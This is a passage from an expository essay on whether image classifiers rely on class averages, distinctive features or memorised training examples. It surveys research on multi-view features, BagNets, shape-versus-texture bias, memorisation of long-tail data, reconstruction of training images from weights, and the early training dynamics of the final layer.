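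A classifier that compared these images with class averages would do better. The average car has 0.9 for wheels, 0.9 for headlights and 0.05 for each cat feature, and the average cat has the reverse. Suppose a car image shows headlights at full strength, no wheels, and a cat's eye at 0.1. The nearest-mean rule gives it a car-minus-cat score of 0.85 × 1 − 0.85 × 0.1, or 0.765. The score is above zero, so the rule correctly labels the image a car. If we ignore noise, the rule classifies every image correctly. So if real networks learn as Allen-Zhu and Li suppose, they don't learn the class averages, even though those averages would work well.

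Allen-Zhu and Li prove a many-class version of this for a simple two-layer network. They also prove that averaging the outputs of several networks trained from different random starts (an ensemble) cuts the error to about a fiftieth or less, because each feature is learned by some of the networks.

Real ensembles also help, but far less. On CIFAR-100, single ResNet-34 networks averaged 71.66% accuracy, and an ensemble of ten reached 76.85%. Size doesn't explain the gain, because when Allen-Zhu and Li trained the sum of ten networks as one large network, it reached only 68.88%. That fits the fading reward, since once one part of the sum has learned wheels, training gives the other parts little reward for learning headlights.

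They then trained a single ResNet-34 to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities instead of the labels, a method called knowledge distillation, and it reached 73.74% accuracy. A network of the same size can therefore learn some of what the ensemble learned, but training on ordinary labels doesn't achieve this. In the multi-view account, the ensemble assigns a small probability of "cat" to a car with cat-like headlights, and the new network can match this only by learning to detect cats' eyes.

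Averaging can also help because networks make different random mistakes. As a control, Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on artificial data without the multi-view structure, and ensembles hardly helped. Their heatmaps of ten ResNet-34s trained on real images from different starts highlight different parts of the same cars, though only for a few photographs. In a larger test, they gave new networks only some of the channels from an intermediate layer of a trained network (a channel is the output of one filter across the image). With 4 channels instead of 32, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 76.09% to 70.84% for single networks, but only from 80.33% to 78.75% for ensembles. This shows that the layer contains a lot of redundant information about the classes, but not that the redundant pieces are things like wheels and headlights. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) still presents the multi-view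 account as a hypothesis.

### When one feature is easier to learn

In Allen-Zhu and Li's example, the features are equally easy to learn, so which ones a network learns depends on chance. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied features of unequal difficulty. They made 100,000 artificial images from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and chose training sets in which two of these properties predicted the label equally well. For example, all the triangles in a set might be red, with no red objects of any other shape. They then used linear probes to measure how well each property could be recovered from the networks' upper layers.

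When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the probes recovered colour almost perfectly from the trained networks but shape much less well, in some layers even less well than before training. When shape and texture were the predictors, the probes recovered shape better than texture. Untrained networks showed the same order (colour, shape, texture), so the property recovered better after training was the one that was already easier to recover with random starting weights.

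An average of the red triangles would be both red and triangular. The networks mostly kept information about color, although the triangular shape was just as typical of the class and just as reliable a cue. However, some information about shape remained, and a probe measures what information is present, not whether the network uses it. Hermann and Lampinen therefore ran a second experiment that measured use directly by making one feature uninformative at test time.

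This experiment used strings of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. A single layer could compute the easy feature, while the hard one needed several. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The networks relied on it when the easy feature predicted the label poorly, but they already relied more on the easy feature when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time. Training used only 256 examples, so the networks might have relied more on the hard feature with a larger training set.

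A shortcut is a feature that solves the training task but fails on other kinds of images. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared in a picture when a dermatologist already suspected cancer. Rulers were therefore a distinctive feature of the cancer photographs, even though they are not a feature of the disease.

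### Classifying from small patches

If training rewards whatever separates the classes, networks may need very little of an object to classify it. Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, using a network that has no access to whole objects. They modified ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters all over an image. Its filters normally combine information over wider and wider areas from layer to layer. They narrowed most of these filters so that each feature vector in the last convolutional layer depends on one patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The images are 224 pixels wide, so even the largest patch covers only about 2% of the picture.

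They called these networks BagNets because each one treats an image as a bag of patches. A BagNet applies the same linear classifier to every patch and averages the results, as in Boubekki and Clemmensen's equation for an ordinary ResNet. But each feature vector in a BagNet depends on only one patch, whereas a region's feature vector in a ResNet can depend on most of the image. The arrangement of the patches doesn't affect a BagNet's logit, so a cat with its ears below its paws would get the same score as a normal cat made up of the same patches.

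On ImageNet, Brendel and Bethge counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five out of 1,000. BagNets got 87.6% with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, measured 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 70.0% for a BagNet with 9-pixel patches. Seeing more of the image at once clearly improves accuracy, but most images can be classified correctly without it.

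The patches with the strongest evidence sometimes show part of the object, such as a flamingo's beak, but for the tench, a large fish, they often show human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding the fish. BagNets recognise book jackets mainly by their text and so confuse them with T-shirts that have writing on them.

These results show what is possible on ImageNet, but ordinary networks may work differently. Brendel and Bethge compared them with BagNets and found that VGG-16 was quite similar, while ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 were less so. Across images, VGG-16's logits had a correlation of 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet. The researchers also scrambled photographs with an algorithm that preserves local textures but destroys the overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these pictures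 very hard to recognize. Finally, they masked several patches of an image, separately and together. In a BagNet, the effects of masking patches add up if the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16, the effects nearly added up when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, but this was less true of deeper and more accurate networks.

In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) tested more directly whether networks use the arrangement of parts. They trained a network limited to small patches, froze it, and fed its features to a second network that could combine them across the whole image. With the features in their original positions, the second network raised accuracy a little on photographs and a lot on hand-drawn sketches. When they moved the features to random but fixed positions before training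 the second network, the gain on photographs disappeared.

The importance of arrangement also varied between ImageNet classes. Farahat and colleagues trained the second network normally and scrambled the features only at test time. The accuracy score fell little for zebras, brain corals and fields of rapeseed, which have characteristic surface patterns, but sharply for water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts. Among the most and least affected classes, the score after scrambling ranged from 5% to 91% of its original value. These results fit the distinctive-feature view well, although they also show that convolutional networks can do more than count patches. Networks combined parts into larger features mainly for classes that small patches couldn't separate. Even for sketches, patches wider than 47 pixels, or 4 to 5% of the image, brought little further gain.

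### Shape against texture

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and neural networks classify images by shape or by texture when the two conflict. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, across 16 categories. They used only source images that all four tested networks had classified correctly, so that failures to recognise the originals couldn't explain the results. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose a category.

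Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. Most of the networks' answers matched the texture. The share that matched the shape was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 gave the label "Indian elephant" a 63.9% probability for the cat with elephant skin.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether this preference comes from the network or from the training images by repainting all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Among the answers of a ResNet-50 that matched either the shape or the texture, 81% matched the shape when it was trained on these pictures, compared with 22% when trained on the original photographs. So the same network can learn shapes, and does so when textures don't separate the classes. The network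 trained on repainted pictures also got 82.6% top-five accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs without further training, whereas the one trained on photographs got 16.4% on the repainted pictures.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise serious doubts about the original test. They point out that the "texture" images also contain colour and pieces of outline. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so texture covers more of the picture than shape does. The human participants answered by clicking on icons showing the categories' silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

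Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead. They took 800 photographs in the same 16 categories and made four altered versions of each. They cut the photograph into 9 tiles and shuffled them to disturb the overall shape, then did the same with 36 tiles to disturb local shape as well. For the other two versions, they smoothed away fine texture with an edge-preserving filter and removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a more modern convolutional network, and the version of CLIP in the table is a vision transformer (a network that relates all parts of an image to one another) trained to match pictures with captions.

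| | 9 shuffled tiles | 36 shuffled tiles | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The basic ResNet-50 does need something that shuffling 36 tiles destroys. But the comparison between shape and texture is uneven because the alterations differ in strength. By the paper's own measures, the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of an image's texture, while shuffling 36 tiles leaves about 18% of its shape. A network that depended heavily on texture might therefore still do fairly well on the smoothed images. Shuffling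 also creates artificial edges.

The result for 9 tiles is stronger evidence because a cat cut into nine shuffled pieces has no cat-shaped outline. The basic ResNet-50 still kept 83% of its accuracy, and the modern networks kept about 95%. People kept 96.5%, so they tolerate the shuffling too.

The same paper also found that ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. One would expect this if networks learn whatever separates the classes, since colour matters in stained tissue and texture distinguishes fields from housing.

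In 2026 researchers were still arguing about how to measure reliance on shape and texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that the original test reports only a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also found that many of the conflict pictures are hard to recognise at all. When convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet label, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. When they could choose only from a short list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Taken at face value, the shorter list raises shape answers from 16% to 40% of all shape and texture answers for the same networks.

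Kim and colleagues built a replacement dataset from 6,000 source images, which they used to make separate pictures for shape and texture. Half of its 20 categories, such as hourglasses, are easiest to recognise by shape, and the other half, such as strawberries, by texture. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. The networks can evidently use either cue by itself, but the gap doesn't establish a preference for texture because the two figures come from different categories.

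Another 2026 paper, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, reports that standard vision networks still mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and that networks trained with guidance from language rely more on shape. Its pictures again give an object of one class the texture of another, so some of the same doubts may apply. CLIP's results in the table suggest the same thing without depending on conflicting cues. Whether texture dominates thus depends on the network, its training and the test. The finding that networks can label most objects correctly without an intact outline has held up.

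### Very small sets of pixels

Carter and colleagues looked for the smallest part of an image that a network could still classify confidently. They started with a complete CIFAR-10 image and masked its pixels one by one, each time choosing the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least. On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough for 99% confidence. That is about 50 of the image's 1,024 pixels, scattered in a way that looks meaningless to people.

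A ResNet-18 classified 95.17% of complete test images correctly, and 94.76% when it had only the best 5% of each image's pixels. With a random 5%, it did no better than guessing. Four people who tried to label images from the best 5% of pixels averaged 19.2% accuracy, when guessing would give 10%.

In larger ImageNet photographs, the network Inception v3 needed about 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence, and many of those pixels lay outside the object. The pixels it needed for a pizza were mostly on the plate and the table, those for a giant panda included the bamboo, and those for a traffic light were in the sky. A network that compared each photograph with an average whole panda would presumably need more of the panda's pixels.

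The pixels that are enough for a network to classify an image may not be the ones it relies on when given the whole image. Carter and colleagues searched a vast number of possible subsets for one that was enough, and the masked images are unlike anything in ordinary training. To show that the subsets carry real information about the classes, they trained new ResNet-18s on only the selected 5% of pixels. These reached 94.96% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, compared with 51.27% for networks trained on random pixels. But the original network's predictions had guided the selection, even for test images. The positions of the selected pixels may therefore reveal those predictions, and a new network could do well by learning to infer them from the positions.

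Their comparison between networks is harder to explain in other ways. One ResNet-18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18, identical except for its random start, classified only 25.8% of the same subsets correctly. The multi-view account would predict this gap if each network had learned its own sufficient features, although the subsets might also depend on quirks of a single network. Ensembles needed larger subsets than their members did, which also fits the multi-view account, because a subset has to work for several networks at once.

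### Averages of distinctive features

The evidence counts against networks using an averaged whole cat, a summary that includes the animal's outline and the arrangement of its parts. It counts much less against averages in feature space, so it doesn't show that networks use no averages at all.

Texture itself shows why. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere in it. A common way to measure those statistics is the Gram matrix. With a_i(r) for the strength of feature i at position r, its entries are

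G_ij = the average, over all positions r, of a_i(r)·a_j(r)

Each entry in the matrix measures how strongly two features occur together, regardless of where they appear in the image. Averaging the matrices of all cat photographs would give a prototype of cat texture. A nearest-mean rule that compared new images with this average would be both a texture detector and a prototype classifier, and it might well classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

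BagNets could also be classifying by class averages. Their feature vector h is an average over the patches of one image, so the class mean for cats is an average over all the patches of all the cat photographs. This mean reflects features such as fur, ears and sofas, but not how they fit together. The final weights could still align with the centred class means, and the network's answers could match those of the nearest-mean rule. Neither the accuracy of BagNets nor the effect of shuffling tiles shows whether either is true.

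A classifier's earlier layers can select the properties that separate the classes, while its last layer compares an image's amounts of those properties with each class's average. This helps to reconcile two sets of results that seem to conflict. In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks gave answers close to those of the nearest-mean rule, and in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, networks of all three designs favoured texture.

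Some of the most striking examples are weaker evidence than they look. A network may appear to pick out a distinctive detail when it uses the fingers around a tench to recognise the fish, but a classifier built on averages would use them too if most photographs of tench contain fingers. Cases in which a network neglects something typical of a class are better evidence. Hermann and Lampinen's networks kept less of the shape than of the colour, although every member of a class had both. In Allen-Zhu and Li's account, a network misses the headlights that nearly all cars have. The fading reward for learning further features explains these omissions better than averaging does, because an average would include whatever the members of a class share.

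The distance claim, that an image's score falls as it moves away from the class mean, is harder to defend. Brendel and Bethge note that five unconnected wheels would give a model like theirs more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle does. If wheels fill a fifth of the patches in the average bicycle photograph, a picture made up entirely of wheels would supply five times as much wheel evidence, even though its feature vector would lie far from the bicycle mean.

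## The case that classifiers rely on many remembered examples

On the third view, a network represents a class as a collection of remembered examples, or several clusters of them, with no single summary. Such a network could correctly label a hairless cat, which looks little like the average cat, or a cat photographed from behind, where a detector for pointed ears doesn't help, if it remembered a few similar photographs from its training set. Mueller suggests that some errors of image classifiers may come from learning one average where people would remember several separate exemplars. But networks can memorize individual examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, points out that standard training can fit over 90% of ImageNet's training images even when the labels are random, and a network can only fit random labels by memorizing which image has which label.

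Remembering a training image can mean that a network labels it correctly only because it trained on that image, or that the network's weights contain enough information to reconstruct it. The evidence for the first comes mostly from large networks, and the evidence for the second mostly from small ones.

### Why rare subtypes call for memory

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subtypes. Photographs of birds, for example, differ in species, viewpoint and setting. A few subtypes are common and many are rare (a "long tail"), so many appear only once in a training set. Feldman assumes that a classifier often can't label a subtype reliably until it has seen an example, so it may have only one image from which to learn a rare subtype.

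If the subtype makes up about 1/n of all photographs, remembering the lone image's label can improve accuracy on new photographs by about 1/n. If the image is an outlier of a kind that will hardly ever appear again, remembering its label gains almost nothing. But one image isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so the most accurate policy is to remember the label in both.

With α for the share of all photographs that belong to a subtype, and E for an average over subtypes, Feldman proves that

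expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ · (expected number of lone training images labelled wrongly)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

The chance that a subtype with share α turns up exactly once in n images is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is the expected share of a subtype that has turned up once. In Feldman's example, there are 50,000 training images and 50,000 subtypes, and the i-th most common subtype has a share proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training images are then the only example of their subtype, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten classes, the best possible classifier has an error rate of about 15%, and a classifier that didn't remember these single examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

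The assumption that subtypes reveal little about one another is strong, since a network presumably learns something about hairless cats from images of tabbies. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets. The argument also doesn't specify how a network remembers. It requires only that learning one image's label also changes the network's answers for other images of the same subtype. A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training image, meets this requirement. Feldman shows that linear classifiers can meet it too if they have many dimensions and the subtypes are different enough. A network with one set of weights per class could therefore remember rare subtypes without comparing new images with stored ones.

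Researchers can test whether memory matters by restricting it. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect a network, usually by adding noise. Feldman cites networks that reached 98% accuracy with private training and 99.2% without it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the figures were 82.7% and 92.8%. The images that private networks get wrong tend to be outliers or atypical, though the noise may also harm learning in general. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) argues that being atypical matters more than being rare. An oddly written 3 doesn't match the pattern that other 3s share, so a network has to remember it by its quirks.

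*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar test with rare classes rather than rare subtypes. When the researchers added a penalty that suppresses memorisation, a vision transformer failed to learn ImageNet classes with fewer than 80 training images. Accuracy improved for some larger classes but not for others.

### What a single training image contributes

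Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much networks depend on individual images. For a training image i,

memorisation of i = P(correct label for i after training with i) − P(correct label for i after training without i)

The memorisation score of a training image i is the chance that a network labels i correctly after training on it, minus the chance that it does so after training without it. If networks label an odd picture of a bobsled correctly 90% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, its memorisation score is 0.7. The influence of i on a test image j is the same difference in the chance of labelling j correctly.

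Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images. For each image, they estimated the effect of leaving it out by comparing the networks trained with it to the about 30% trained without it. They used the same networks for every image, whereas leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs for a collection of 50,000 images.

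About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Images with scores near 0 look typical, while those with scores near 1 are atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing the images that scored at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The difference is modest, but if the memorised images had been mostly useless, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

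Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of one training image and one test image from the same class, in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | Pairs | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

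Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which reflects how people collected the images. But more than 80% were below 0.4, and most of these were similar pictures from different series. Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, which is consistent with the long-tail argument.

When Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the drop came from the 888 affected test images, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. The researchers had chosen the training images for their effect on these same test images, so the drop on new images would probably be smaller.

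Most memorised images had no such measured benefit. On CIFAR-100, fewer than 6% of the 18,099 training images with memorisation scores above 0.25 strongly influenced a test image. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, notes that networks memorise mislabelled images as well as useful rare ones. In Allen-Zhu and Li's account, networks memorise leftover training images by their random noise, which doesn't help with new images. Many of the 18,099 could have been memorised this way, though a larger test set would presumably reveal more useful ones.

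*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reports a smaller test with rare examples of the digit 9. The researchers trained 100 models on random 80% subsets of the training set and found that the ten most memorised examples each appeared only once in the full set.

A nearest-mean rule with fixed features couldn't depend so much on one image, because removing one of the 500 training images in a CIFAR-100 class barely moves the mean. But retraining a network without an image also changes the features. To separate these effects, Feldman and Zhang trained a ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, kept its feature vectors and retrained only the final layer on 4,000 random subsets. With the features fixed, only 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25.

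The earlier layers, which had trained on every image, had evidently placed the odd images close to others of their class, so the final layer could label them without having trained on them. These results fit an account in which the network uses class means but also learns exceptions. The earlier layers learn to map unusual cats, some of them one by one, close to ordinary cats, and the final layer can still label each image by the nearest class mean.

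### Recovering training pictures from the weights

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered pictures from the weights of small two-class networks. Their method relies on a theorem about networks that train for a very long time. Write θ for all the weights together, f(x) for the network's output on image x, and g(x) for its gradient, the list of how much each weight affects that output. Apart from their overall scale, the weights approach a state in which

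θ = λ₁·y₁·g(x₁) + … + λₙ·yₙ·g(xₙ)

The label yᵢ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The number λᵢ is never negative, and it is zero unless image xᵢ is "on the margin", meaning that no training image has a smaller lead for its correct label. The final weights therefore depend directly on only the hardest training images.

This equation gives the remembered-examples view its best mathematical support. In a network with L layers and no biases after the first layer, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c to the power L. It follows that f(x) = (1/L)·θ·g(x), and substituting the sum for θ gives

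f(x) = (1/L) · [λ₁·y₁·g(x₁)·g(x) + … + λₙ·yₙ·g(xₙ)·g(x)]

Each product g(xᵢ)·g(x) measures how similarly the outputs for the two images depend on the weights. So the output for x is a weighted vote among training images, as in an exemplar model, except that only images on the margin contribute.

The same equation can also describe a classifier that relies on class averages. For a linear classifier, g(x) is x itself, so the weights are a weighted sum of training images. If the classes are equally large and all the λs are equal, that sum points along the difference between the class means, as in the nearest-mean rule. If only a few λs are above zero, the classifier depends on a few borderline training images.

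Haim and colleagues recovered the images by starting with random pictures and random λs and adjusting both until the right-hand side of the first equation came close to the known weights. They used fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. One network had learned to tell animals from vehicles using 500 CIFAR-10 images, and another to tell odd from even digits using 500 MNIST images. The method recovered dozens of slightly noisy but recognisable training images from each network. The good reconstructions were of images on or near the margin, as the theorem predicts.

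The researchers ran the method 100 times on each network, which produced 100,000 candidate pictures, and found the best ones by comparing them with the real training set. Someone without that set would have trouble telling the true reconstructions from the rest. The networks also had unusually small starting weights in their first layer and trained for a million passes, although 10,000 passes gave similar results. Reconstruction became harder as the training set grew towards 1,000 images. The researchers left convolutional networks for future work.

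They also adjusted pictures to make the same networks' output as high or as low as possible. This mostly gave blurry pictures that "probably represent the averages of each class". The same weights can thus yield either specific training images or something like class averages, depending on the method.

### How far reconstruction extends

*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extends the method to more than two classes, to training with ordinary weight decay and to 5,000 training images. It leaves convolutional networks and ResNets to future work. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026), by Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, proves that training data can be approximately recovered from a simple model in which only the last layer learns, if the network is wide enough. In experiments, they recovered sets of 10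 or 100 CIFAR-10 images from fully connected networks with two to five layers, with better results on wider networks. They used the weights from before training, which an outsider would rarely have.

The method struggles with large training sets, probably because it has only one equation per weight but at least one unknown per pixel value. A wide network can have more weights than the roughly 307,000 pixel values in a hundred CIFAR-10 images. But ImageNet's 1.28 million training images contain about 190 billion pixel values at the usual 224 by 224 pixels, and a ResNet-50 has only about 25 million weights. The equations alone therefore can't recover the whole training set, though a network might still reveal a few of its images.

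A deeper problem is that the equations don't have a unique solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, prove that two training images can be merged if they have the same label and switch on the same units in a two-layer network. For such images, g changes in a straight line between one and the other, so

λ₁·g(x₁) + λ₂·g(x₂) = (λ₁ + λ₂)·g(x̄), where x̄ = (λ₁·x₁ + λ₂·x₂)/(λ₁ + λ₂)

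The weighted average of the two images, x̄, accounts for the weights exactly as well as the two originals do. Any other image that has the same label and activates the same units can be merged into the average too. A list of remembered images and a shorter list of averages can therefore describe the same network.

Refael and colleagues also proved that a single image can be split into two invented ones, and that some solutions lie arbitrarily far from the true images if the training set doesn't span the whole space of possible images. Haim and colleagues had narrowed the search by assuming that pixel values lay in a known range. When Refael and colleagues shifted all the CIFAR training pixels by a constant and left out this assumption, the recovered pictures resembled averages of several training images. With a larger shift, the method failed entirely. Reconstruction shows that weights can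 contain a lot of information about particular images, but not that the network classifies new images by comparing them with those images rather than with averages.

### Several prototypes or many exemplars

*On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) describes reconstruction as approximating N training images with M invented ones, each with its own weight. Theories of classification can also be ordered by the size of M. At the low end is a single prototype, with one invented image per class, and at the high end is a full set of exemplars, with M equal to N and the training set copied perfectly. Several prototypes per class, like the four centroids that Wang and colleagues used, lie in between.

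Rare subtypes can't show where a network falls between using prototypes and remembering individual examples. If a training set contains only one hairless cat, the average of its hairless cats is that one picture. Feldman and Zhang's most striking pairs of training and test images are therefore as compatible with a separate prototype for each small subtype as with remembered examples.

A common subtype could show whether a classifier compares images with a cluster's mean or with the nearest exemplars. Suppose 50 tabbies form a cluster in feature space, and we remove a few that look alike, along with others from the opposite side so that the mean stays the same. A new tabby that resembles the removed ones should get the same score as before if the classifier uses the mean, but a lower score if it uses the nearest exemplars, because the closest ones are gone. The test works only if similarity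 falls quickly with distance. Otherwise, an exemplar model also gives weight to nearly the whole cluster.

This test requires keeping the features fixed, because retraining the whole network could change every tabby's position in feature space. Feldman and Zhang kept the features fixed in their experiment with the final layer, and their results suggest that this layer hardly depends on individual examples. The test is harder to run on earlier layers, because removing the tabbies would also change the features used to measure the gap.

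## How reliance on averages changes during training

A classifier may depend on class averages early in training and on something else later. The dependence is strongest at the very start, and for the final layer the reason can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

### The first step follows the class means

Take the final layer alone, with fixed features and with all weights and biases at zero. Every logit is then zero, so each of the C classes gets a probability of 1/C. For an image with feature vector h, gradient descent changes the weights of class c in proportion to

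(1 − p_c)·h if the image belongs to class c

−p_c·h if it belongs to another class

Now average these changes over a training set in which all classes are equally large. The images of class c make up 1/C of the set, so the h in the first line contributes μ_c/C. Every image, whatever its class, also contributes −h/C, and these terms average to −μ_G/C. With η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, the first step is

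change in w_c = (η/C)·(μ_c − μ_G) = (η/C)·m_c

Each class's weights therefore move exactly along its centred class mean. The formula does not include the spread or shape of the classes, because the network's predictions are equally uncertain for every image, so every image counts equally.

After one step, the weights match the nearest-mean rule, but the biases, which stay at zero, do not. In the fur and ears example, the cat weights correctly point along (0, 1) and the dog weights along (0, −1), but the boundary lies at an ear score of 0 instead of 2, so about 84% of dogs are classified as cats. Subtracting the overall average from the features before training, as programmers often do with pixels, fixes this.

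With unequal classes, the step gains a second term. Write π_c for the share of images in class c and μ_all for the average over all images:

change in w_c = η·π_c·(μ_c − μ_all) + η·(π_c − 1/C)·μ_all

The second term raises the logits of common classes for almost any image that resembles the overall average. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) reports a similar effect in whole networks, which first learn how often each answer occurs, regardless of the input. In a balanced dataset like CIFAR-10, every class is equally common, so there are no differences in frequency to learn.

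Real training also differs from the derivation in that the last layer's weights usually start as small random numbers, each step uses a batch of perhaps 128 images instead of the whole set, and the features change along with the weights. The formula gives the general direction in which the last layer's weights move early in training, but not how long they keep moving that way.

### From means to covariances

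The classifier's reliance on averages doesn't last long. In the fur-and-ears example, with centred features and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step sets the cat weights for fur and ears to (0, 0.05). The second step adds about (−0.0025, 0.045), so fur already has a slightly negative weight, which begins to correct for the pointier ears of furry animals. If the probabilities stayed linear in the logits, the steps would continue until the weights were in the ratio −1 to 4, which is Fisher's discriminant.

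Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, worked out this sequence for a single artificial neuron and added one more stage. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which uses random batches.) Their two classes fill two rectangles in a plane, and all the other input dimensions are noise. The neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through an S-shaped function that limits the output's range. They trained it with squared error instead of cross-entropy.

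To see which properties of the data affect the weights, they wrote the S-shaped function as a power series in the weighted sum. The first term in the resulting formula for the training step involves one input value at a time, so only the class means matter, and the weights turn towards

w ∝ μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ and μ₋ are here the means of the two classes' inputs. The next term involves products of two input values. These bring in the covariances, and the weights turn towards Fisher's discriminant:

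w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹·(μ₊ − μ₋)

The third term adds no new information. The fourth involves products of four input values, so it depends on higher-order statistics, meaning relationships among three or more values that the means and covariances don't determine. Normally distributed classes have no such relationships. Rectangular classes, however, have straight edges and corners, and a boundary that accounts for these can separate the two classes perfectly where Fisher's discriminant still makes mistakes.

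In simulations, the neuron's weights passed through these stages in order. Its boundary stayed a straight line, so the neuron wasn't moving from simple functions to complicated ones. Only the information that determined the line's tilt became more detailed.

### Training on imitations of real images

The power series doesn't carry over easily to networks with several layers, so Refinetti and colleagues tested those networks experimentally. They made imitations of CIFAR-10 that keep some statistics of the pixels and lose others. For the crudest one, they fitted a normal (Gaussian) distribution to each class and drew new "images" from it. These match the mean and covariance of the real class but not its higher-order statistics, and they look like coloured fog. For the second, they used a separate generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce fake pictures, for each class. The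 third and most realistic set came from a diffusion model, a more capable image generator, and another classifier labelled the pictures.

They then trained copies of a ResNet-18 from the same starting weights, one on the real images and one on each set of imitations, and tested all of them on real images. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on Gaussian images was as accurate as the one trained on real images. The match lasted about 1,000 steps with the GAN images and about 2,000 with the diffusion images.

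Fifty steps is very early in training. At 128 images per step, the network had processed only 6,400 of the 50,000 training images, and the full run made 200 passes through all of them. The Gaussian images preserve the covariances as well as the means, so the match doesn't show that the network used only the means, even during those 50 steps. Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee the same answers, and Refinetti and colleagues call for finer measures.

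The order seems fairly general. A two-layer network, two other convolutional designs and a vision transformer all showed it on CIFAR-10. So did a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, which helps rule out the possibility that the order comes only from random starting weights favouring simple statistics. The researchers didn't repeat the test on ImageNet, where they would have needed a generator for each of 1,000 classes.

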